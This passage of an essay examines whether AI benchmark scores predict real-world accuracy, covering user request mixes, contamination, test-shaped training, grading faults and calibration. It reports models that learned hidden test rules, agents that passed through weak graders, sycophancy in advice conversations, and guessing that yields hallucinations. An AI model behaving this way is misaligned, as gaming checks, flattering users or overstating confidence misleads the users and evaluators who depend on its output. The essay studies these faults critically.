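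- Check whether unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, affect the scores.
- Choose questions that represent the whole set of relevant tasks, and include reworded versions.
- Explain the limitations of any reused questions.
- Test for contamination, and keep some questions private.
- Report sample sizes and uncertainty.
- Study the kinds of mistake that models make.
- Justify the claim of validity, with reference to real uses.

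They apply this advice to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. They consider the benchmark generally valid for measuring grade-school mathematics, but want greater clarity when people use it to measure logical reasoning. A claim about answering questions in general goes much further beyond what GSM8K tests.

### What people ask chatbots

A tester who wants a representative sample needs to know what people ask. The largest study sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. By June 2025, 73% of conversations had nothing to do with work, The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reported. About 29% of use was practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring, 24% was seeking information, and another 24% was writing, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages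 Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that these three categories were still the largest in August 2026, and that people outside work mostly use ChatGPT to seek information and clarification.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies conversations with Claude by what they produce. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). In personal conversations, explanations made up 25% and recommendations 22%. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* describes a separate study of a million conversations, about 6% of which sought advice on personal decisions, such as whether to take a job or leave a relationship. Anthropic reports that these requests were mainly about health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal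 finance (11%).

These records look quite different from the Artificial Analysis index, which gives three quarters of its weight to coding, science and office work. The rest covers factual questions, which resemble some requests for information, and very hard exam questions, which few people ask. Nothing in the index closely resembles tutoring, recommendations or relationship advice. It isn't meant to represent ordinary conversation, though, and its coding tests suit some users well. Coding accounted for 35% of use on Claude's website and apps in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

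Copying the mix of requests from one of these records into a test wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the records differ. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) examined Australian conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that 14.7% were requests for practical guidance, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global data. The difference may be due more to who contributes to WildChat than to how Australians use chatbots. OpenAI's figures are also incomplete, because its *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out accounts that organisations manage.

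The mix of questions also changes over time. Anthropic found that medical questions and requests for emotional support rise at weekends, and that tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May. A model that is bad at tax would make more mistakes around the deadline, even though its benchmark scores would be the same.

Finally, the categories are broad. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that "seeking information" includes interpreting symptoms, clarifying the law and celebrity trivia. A test could have the right share of questions in this category even if all of those questions were trivia. The ten most common tasks on Claude's website made up only 19% of its traffic in February 2026, so a short list of typical requests would miss most of what people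 use it for.

### Questions that are hard to put in a test

Some kinds of question are rare in tests because they are hard to write or mark, and language is one obstacle. Raji and colleagues note that GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE test only English, although their creators describe them as general tests of language understanding. Translating tests only partly solves this. Someone in Peru who asks about tax in Spanish needs a model that understands Spanish and knows Peruvian tax law, but a translated American exam wouldn't test its knowledge of that law. OpenAI reports that Peru was among the countries rising fastest in its rankings of use per person in the second quarter of 2026.

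Users also leave out details needed to answer their questions, which an exam would normally supply. Someone might ask a chatbot, "Can I take this with my blood pressure tablets?" without naming either medicine, and a good adviser would ask for the names. Other questions are ambiguous, such as one about the rate of capital gains tax, which depends on the country, the year and sometimes the person's income. Anthropic observes that prompts are often terse and informal. It also found that a typical conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds, which gives the user many chances to add missing details.

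Most benchmarks would give no credit for a sensible request for clarification. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% based at least some of their scoring on an exact match with a correct answer, and 40.7% used no other scoring method. If a question doesn't make clear which medicine the user means, a model that guesses could therefore score higher than one that asks.

Exact matching is even less suitable when there is no single right answer, as with many questions about careers or relationships. A tester can ask people or another language model to rate the answers, but the raters may disagree for good reasons. Bean and colleagues advise testers to consider the range of ratings as well as the average, and to check whether different groups of raters differ. Testers can also look for specific faults such as sycophancy, which includes giving undeserved praise and abandoning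 a position when the user objects. Using an automatic classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which users sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Multiple-choice tests are easier to mark, but they require a model to choose an answer rather than produce one. A patient doesn't arrive with four possible diagnoses, one of which is correct. A model that knows the answers to 60% of a test's questions and can rule out two of the four options on the rest would score 80% on average by guessing between the remaining two. The usual correction for guessing lowers this only to 73%, because it assumes that each guess had a one-in-four chance of being right. Without the options, the model would score 60%. Of the benchmarks in the review, 18.5% used only multiple-choice questions.

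Tests can also make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a test puts ten easy sums into one question and gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would get the whole question right only about 60% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Most people's questions are also far easier than the exam questions in HLE-Diamond.

### From the test's mix to the user's mix

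Whether an average is too high or too low for a given user depends on the mix of questions and on how often the model gets each type wrong. Let eₖ be the model's error rate on questions of type k, tₖ the share of that type in the test and uₖ its share in use. Then

error on the test = Σₖ tₖeₖ

error in use = Σₖ uₖeₖ

and subtracting one from the other gives

error in use − error on the test = Σₖ (uₖ − tₖ)eₖ

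The table works through an invented example in which users often leave out details that exam questions would supply.

| Type of question | Error rate | Share in test | Share in use | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 5% | 50% | 20% | −1.5 points |
| Explanations | 10% | 40% | 30% | −1.0 points |
| Questions with missing details | 60% | 10% | 50% | +24.0 points |

The error on the test is 2.5 + 4 + 6 = 12.5%, so the model appears to be right about seven times in eight. The error in use is 1 + 3 + 30 = 34%, so users get a wrong answer about one time in three. The whole 21.5-point gap comes from the mix of questions, not from cheating or mistakes in the answer keys.

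The error rate can also be lower in use than on the benchmark. If 80% of users' questions were about simple facts, 15% asked for explanations and 5% had missing details, the error rate in use would be 8.5%.

Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so the differences between them add up to zero. The mix therefore wouldn't matter if a model had the same error rate on every type. The gap is large only when error rates differ a lot and the test contains too few questions of the types the model does badly on, which is why it matters so much that an adviser does well across many types of question.

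Changing the mix of questions can also change which model is best. Suppose a second model has error rates of 10%, 15% and 30% on the same three types. Its error rate on the test is 14%, slightly worse than the first model's 12.5%, but its error rate in use is 21.5%, compared with the first model's 34%. Someone who chose by average test score would pick the first model, which makes about 58% more mistakes in use.

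The formula assumes that the model does equally well on a given type of question in the test and in use. If users phrase their questions less clearly than the test does, the error rate on each type may rise from eₖ to some higher rate e′ₖ, which adds another term:

Σₖ uₖ(e′ₖ − eₖ)

In the example, if vague wording raised the error on users' requests for explanations from 10% to 20%, the total error would rise by 3 percentage points to 37%.

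Types of question that the test leaves out cause more uncertainty. If they make up 20% of use, they could contribute anywhere from 0 to 20 percentage points to the overall error rate. We can't narrow that range from the test score without a further assumption, such as that the AI has a strong general ability.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. *The Benchmark Trap* argues that benchmarks replace the weights that matter in practice with convenient ones. Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, says that 80% accuracy might be enough to classify irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat might want 99% or more. To allow for this, a user could multiply each error rate by the harm a mistake would do, as well as by the share of use.

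Anthropic's figures on sycophancy show that an AI can fail more often on one subject than on others. Relationships made up 12% of requests for guidance, and 25% of those conversations were sycophantic, compared with 9% overall. If the shares and the rates describe the same conversations, relationships accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, or 3 of the 9 percentage points). The overall rate would be too optimistic for someone who mainly wanted advice about a partner.

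### Uneven ability

Researchers call a model's ability "jagged" when it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models the consequences for organisations that choose AI systems by their benchmark scores. In the model, an organisation loses more from errors than the benchmark indicates exactly when it uses the system most for the tasks the system handles worst, as the weighting formula also implies.

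Gans applies this result to decisions such as when to introduce a system, whether to study one's own mix of tasks first, which faults to fix and when to check the answers. An organisation that knows its own mix may find that fixing one weak area is worth far more than it would expect from the public benchmark. Gans recommends that providers publish results by category so that organisations can apply their own weights. The paper's argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how large the gap is for any real system.

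A related paper treats the problem as one of distance. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), tasks lie along a line, and the model knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Its expected error is greatest in the middle of a long gap. Gans compares this to a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance in short gaps and 80% in long ones, so the average gap they experience is

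0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Someone who considered any gap over 6 metres unsafe would be wrong to rely on the 5-metre average. If the supports are scattered at random, the average experienced gap is twice the ordinary average. Doubling the number of supports halves every gap but doesn't change this ratio. Gans suggests that this helps explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores improve.

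This effect, known as the inspection paradox, depends on how the benchmark samples tasks. A tester who measured every gap once would underestimate the risk, while one who picked random points along the bridge would land in the long gaps 80% of the time and estimate it correctly. The paradox is therefore another reason to sample from real use, but it doesn't show that every benchmark is too optimistic.

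Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring a model's unevenness by comparing it with people. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, capped at 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so a model with the same result on every task, whether above or below the human average, has a J of 0.

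They illustrate the method with two benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on AIME, 1.99 standard deviations above the human experts' average of 6.24 (standard deviation 3.5). On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, it scored 41%, 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2%. These results gave it a J of 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on both benchmarks, and its J was lower, at 0.91, mainly because it did much better on the puzzles.

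Two benchmarks are far too few to show that models in general are becoming more even, and the human groups weren't comparable, since one consisted of experts. A low J also wouldn't guarantee that a model's accuracy in use is close to its test score. A model that matched the average person at everything would have a J of 0, but it would still make more mistakes on the subjects that people find hard. A list of error rates by type of question would be more useful than J to someone choosing an adviser.

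### Rating the demands of each question

Sorting questions by subject may not be enough, because two mathematics questions can differ enormously in difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, instead sort questions by what they require of a model. Their method, called ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), works as follows:

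1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more, following written descriptions of each level. Eleven scales cover capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person.
2. The model under test answers all the questions. There are 16,108 of them, from 20 benchmarks.
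3. For each scale, the researchers plot the model's success rate at each level of demand. At each level, they use only questions whose other demands are no higher.
4. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

For example, in one well-known puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the task is to say where Sally will look for it. The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) suggests that this puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. To check GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample of questions and agree on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings were close to theirs, with an average agreement of 0.86 out of 1.

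Unlike an average, an ability on one of these scales shouldn't depend much on the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't have changed.

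The scales also help explain why scores differ so much between tests presented as measuring the same thing. GSM8K and OlymMATH Hard are both presented as tests of mathematical reasoning, but a small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on the first and 13.3% on the second. The model's ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, while OlymMATH Hard requires about level 4, and sometimes 5, on several scales at once. On the science test GPQA, the model scored 59.1%, slightly less than its 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy. GPQA's reasoning was easier, but its questions also required a lot of scientific knowledge.

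Zhou and colleagues used two criteria to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers claim. A benchmark is sensitive to a claimed ability if its questions have an average demand of at least 2 on that ability's scale and a standard deviation of at least 1, which ensures a range of levels. It is specific if the average demand on every other scale is below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks fully met both criteria. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but it was sensitive to knowledge of applied and social sciences instead. MedCalcBench, presented as a test of medical calculation, was sensitive mainly to the ability to find relevant details in the information provided.

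These criteria are strict, and the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. A benchmark whose questions all had a logical demand of exactly 3 would fail the sensitivity criterion, though it would clearly involve logic. Specificity is also hard to achieve when realistic questions call for several abilities at once. Still, the results are a good reason to look at a benchmark's questions before relying on its name. Averaging several benchmarks covers more abilities, but a low average doesn't show which ability is lacking.

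Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict how likely each of 15 models was to answer a particular question correctly. To test the predictions, they compared pairs of questions, one that the model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, and counted how often the prediction was higher for the correct one. Random guesses would be higher for the correct one half the time.

| Questions to predict | Right order | Average calibration error |
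|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 1 point |
| New tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| New benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate. A model's average accuracy is a very weak baseline because it assigns every question the same chance of success, so it ranks questions no better than guessing. A better comparison is a language model the researchers trained to predict success from the question's text. It did about as well on familiar tasks and almost as well on new ones, with 79%, but fell further behind on new benchmarks.

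These results are encouraging for anyone deciding whether to trust a model with a particular question, but 75% still leaves many mistakes. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and few of the questions are at level 5 or above, so newer models would need harder ones. Users' questions would also be a tougher test than a new benchmark, because many of them lack details or a single right answer. But GPT-4o could rate a sample of them on the same scales, which would show where the benchmarks fall short. Most of the 20 benchmarks in the preprint, for example, required no understanding of other people's beliefs and intentions, which a model would need to give advice about a relationship.

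## How scores can rise without competence

A score can also be misleading about the questions a test does cover. It may rise because a developer trained the model on the answers, drilled it in the test's format, or published only its best result, none of which necessarily makes the model a better adviser. Marking mistakes distort scores too, though they often lower them.

### Contamination

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists common ways that test questions and answers get into training data. Developers can collect them by accident from the web, which includes copies of the tests and blog posts that work through the questions. Question-and-answer sets used for later training may contain similar items, and some developers add test questions on purpose. Most developers try to filter out test questions by deleting training text that shares long runs of words with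 a test, but *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes that reworded questions often get past such filters. An agent with web access may also find the published answers while taking the test.

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they look for leaked test questions in what it writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the official answer, and none of it had been in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a typing error. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

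The researchers then recalculated each model's average, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The penalty drops ERNIE from first place to last, but it assumes that ERNIE would have got every leaked question wrong without the leak. The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, make that doubtful. ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of the questions, and the penalty cut its score from 91.2% to 17.2%, so it must have answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the others. It may have memorised some of the others without reciting them, which would have raised that 86% too. Still, the 16.6-point drop in ERNIE's average measures how much of it came from leaked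 questions, which could be much more than the leak added.

To measure how much leaked answers raise scores, Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out which was right. Singh made two copies of each of two models and trained each copy on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other had not. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost the same after Singh reworded the tasks, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after a deeper change to their structure.

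The experiment shows that rewording a test won't necessarily remove the advantage of having seen the original. Its figures don't measure how much contamination adds to a real benchmark score, because a model can often solve real questions without having seen them, and because the gain depends on how strongly the experimenter applies the extra training.

### Training shaped like the test

A developer can raise a score without using any of the test's questions, for example by writing thousands of similar ones or by teaching the model what the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing". It can also happen unintentionally. Bean and colleagues point out that when researchers keep whichever techniques do best on a popular benchmark, those techniques end up specially suited to it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, where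 models may become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular with its voters. These gains are misleading only to the extent that the practice doesn't improve the model's answers elsewhere.

One way to detect this is to make small changes to familiar tasks. The MaxxBench test alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of this drop may have occurred because the altered tasks are harder. To rule that out, a tester would need results from people or models that had never encountered the originals.

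The same researchers found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had learned rules that appear only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no limits set on the voices. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

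An automatic judge produced these counts, and a model might guess some of the rules, since any harmony textbook gives vocal ranges. Guessing is less likely to explain an earlier finding by Schaeffer and Räuker. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule.

### Shortcuts

Some tests contain clues that let a model answer correctly without doing the task. If the longest of four options is right 40% of the time, a model that always picks the longest will score 40% without reading the questions. Testers can check for clues by showing a model only the options. A score well above 25% means the options contain clues. Singh prevented such clues in the LeakScale experiment by balancing the position and value of the right answers. Before the extra training, both models scored between 24.6% and 25.0%, as expected if there were no clues to exploit.

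AI agents can also take shortcuts, because a program often checks only the final result of a task. An early version of τ-bench, a customer-service test, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks. Auditors estimated that this kind of fault overstated performance by 38%.

Coding tests can likewise be too easy to pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote plausible but wrong fixes for the problems in SWE-bench Verified, found those that passed, and added tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 problems and lowered the top five agents' scores by 14.6 points on average.

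### Wrong answer keys

An error in the answer key usually lowers a good model's score. It raises the score only if the model gives the same wrong answer, perhaps because its training data contained the question writer's misconception or the key itself.

Hard tests are especially prone to wrong answer keys because their makers select questions that models fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), for example, kept only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key, and models fail all of those and 20% of the rest. The filter keeps 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, so the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 21%.

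Audits of the exam have found error rates of about this size. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific papers, reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and it may not be a gas. Phan and colleagues then checked biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

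Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or answer key had been wrong. The reviewers consulted models' answers when deciding which questions needed attention, which may have biased the corrections slightly towards answers that models tend to give.

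Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives "error rates" of 2% to 31% for groups of subjects in MMLU, a 57-subject exam, and 42% for GSM8K. But the chart labels these numbers "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. If it means that here, the error rate across a whole test could be far lower.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent mistakes by models on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to the question or the answer key, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key gave the same value as √6P/18. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

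That rise comes partly from the method. On four of the six benchmarks, including this one, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They removed 86 of the 202 questions from this exam. If the model had scored zero on those 86, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. Removing faulty questions is right, but nobody looked for wrong keys that had given the model credit for wrong answers. The corrected score may therefore be somewhat too high, although the original was clearly much too low.

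CritPt, a research-level physics test, doesn't have this problem, because the physicists checked questions regardless of how the model had done. They covered 56 of its 70 questions and worked out their own solutions because they didn't have the official ones. Before they changed any wording, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in marking.

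### Selective reporting

Even a sound test gives misleading results if developers publish only the good ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, let a small group of developers test several private versions of a model and publish only one score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. That would be a large advantage, since the top models from four companies were within 22 points of each other in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

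The site's operators disputed the simulation, arguing that the version with the highest score may be the best one. They have a point, because chance alone has a small effect. If ten versions are equally good, it will put the highest score about 1.5 standard errors above their true rating, or 15 points if the standard error is 10 points. A gain of 100 points would require either very few votes or real differences between the versions. If the versions really differ, a developer that releases the best one deserves its rating.

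But chance does play some part. The researchers also submitted multiple versions to the real site and concluded that this can bring an advantage even when the models are identical. A rating is also misleading if the version people voted on isn't the one the developer releases. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised versions of Llama 4 to climb the rankings, and said it may have trained on test data. Meta disputed this.

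Developers can also choose the prompts and settings that suit their own model. Stanford HAI notes that some models have done worse in independent tests than in their developers' reports. An index avoids much of this problem if its publisher runs every test itself, under the same rules for each model.

### Scores on fresh questions

If a high score came mostly from memorised answers, it should fall sharply on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, and discarded any problem on which a second person got a different answer.

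They also checked that the two sets were alike. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

The most affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems, and several families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on them at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate the original questions tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions. But the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

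Zhang and colleagues give two possible reasons why the leading models' scores held up. Their developers may have been more careful about contamination, or the models may have learned to reason well enough that having seen the old questions no longer mattered. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and a company would be unlikely to protect just one of its models from contamination.

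A much newer comparison is even more reassuring. AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Artificial Analysis index, has both public and private questions. It adds marks for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, giving a net score from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports that in October 2026, public and private net scores had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If many developers had trained on the public questions and gained much from it, public scores would have been noticeably higher.

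This check can't rule out that leaked questions raised some models' scores. One model with a 20-point advantage on the public questions would move the average difference by only 0.23 points. If net scores have a standard deviation of 30, a correlation of 0.991 is also consistent with a typical gap of about 4 points between a model's two scores. And Artificial Analysis had just removed questions that had become too easy, some of which might have leaked.

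The check also can't detect anything that raises both scores equally. Training on thousands of short factual questions in the same style would do this, and so would an overly generous grader. GSM1k has the same limitation, since a model drilled on school word problems would do well on both sets. Neither comparison shows how a model would do on questions that users phrase badly or that have no single answer.

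Comparisons with a harder test are less informative. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and 0% on the harder DeepSWE, and suggested that the first score might partly reflect contamination. But the difference in difficulty could also explain the gap, even if the model had never seen the answers to SWE-Bench Pro.

### Errors that averaging leaves in

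Averaging many tests reduces some of these distortions and leaves others untouched. Write the score of model i on test j as

sᵢⱼ = aᵢ + b + cᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the score the model deserves, b is inflation that every model gets on every test, cᵢ is extra inflation that one model gets on every test, and eᵢⱼ is an error specific to one model on one test. The average over k tests is

s̄ᵢ = aᵢ + b + cᵢ + (1/k) Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

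If the specific errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6 points, their average over k tests has a standard deviation of 6/√k. That is 1.9 points for ten tests and 0.6 for a hundred. The other terms don't change with the number of tests.

Suppose an accurate score would be 80 for model A and 77 for model B. Both scores are inflated by 5 points, and B's by 6 more because its developer trained it heavily on test-like material. Without the errors specific to each test, A would score 85 and B 88. If those errors are roughly bell-shaped, A will still score higher on a single test about 36% of the time. Averaging over more tests makes the wrong ranking more likely, because A will have the higher average only 13% of the time with ten tests and almost never with a hundred.

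The 5 extra points that both models get don't affect their ranking, but someone who needs at least 85% accuracy would accept A, which would score only 80% without them.

Score inflation is usually partly shared between models and partly uneven. On MaxxBench, both models lost a similar number of points and kept their order, which looks mostly like shared inflation. Leaks were much more uneven across the four base models, and ERNIE's affected coding, knowledge, mathematics and science, so averaging across those subjects wouldn't remove its advantage. Stricter checks on SWE-bench Verified changed the rank of all 30 leading agents, although the new order still correlated with the old one at 0.82.

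Marking errors can affect models just as unevenly. On the physics benchmark PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 20 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro before the corrections and level with it afterwards. In an index that gave this test a weight of 10%, the errors would have lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's score by 2 points relative to Gemini's, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

Tests that can go wrong in different ways are more useful than tests that only cover different subjects. In the Artificial Analysis index, AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode use private tasks and together make up 30% of the weight. Training on leaked public questions would not raise a model's score on that part, although practice on similar office and coding work could.

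## Whether higher scores bring better judgement of what the model knows

Even an average free of these distortions would count only right answers, but an AI adviser also has to identify which of its answers are doubtful. If models that get more questions right are also better at this, a high average would be evidence of both abilities.

### Measuring confidence

A tester can ask a model for the probability that each of its answers is right. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A gives 90% for five answers, four of which are right, and 60% for the other five, two of which are right. Model B gives 60% for all ten.

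Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with results. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence p̄ and the share of right answers ȳ. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Model A's gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 percentage points, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. Model B's ECE is 0 because it is right exactly 60% of the time, which matches its confidence.

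Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Model A's answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, which gives (12 + 5)/24 ≈ 0.71. Model B scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

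The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Model A scores 0.225 and model B scores 0.24.

Model B has the better ECE, but model A is more useful to someone with time to check five answers. Checking the five that A gave with 60% confidence would catch three of its four mistakes. Checking any five of B's answers would catch two on average, and no change to B's stated confidence would help a user find its mistakes. A tester who knew A's record could relabel its 90% as 80% and its 60% as 40%, which would lower its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.20.

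The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards a model for reporting its actual chance of being right. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 70% confidence and 0.30 if it reports certainty. But the score also depends on how often the model is right. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores about 0.05, far better than one that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70%, although both are perfectly calibrated.

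### The incentive to guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is only 10% sure of an answer therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by giving it instead of abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit, but its marking guide may rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

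A tester can remove the incentive by deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected gain from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points. At that price, a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9.

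Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model looks better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

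o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the researchers told both models that mistakes would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. The original lead therefore seems to have come from o4-mini guessing more often.

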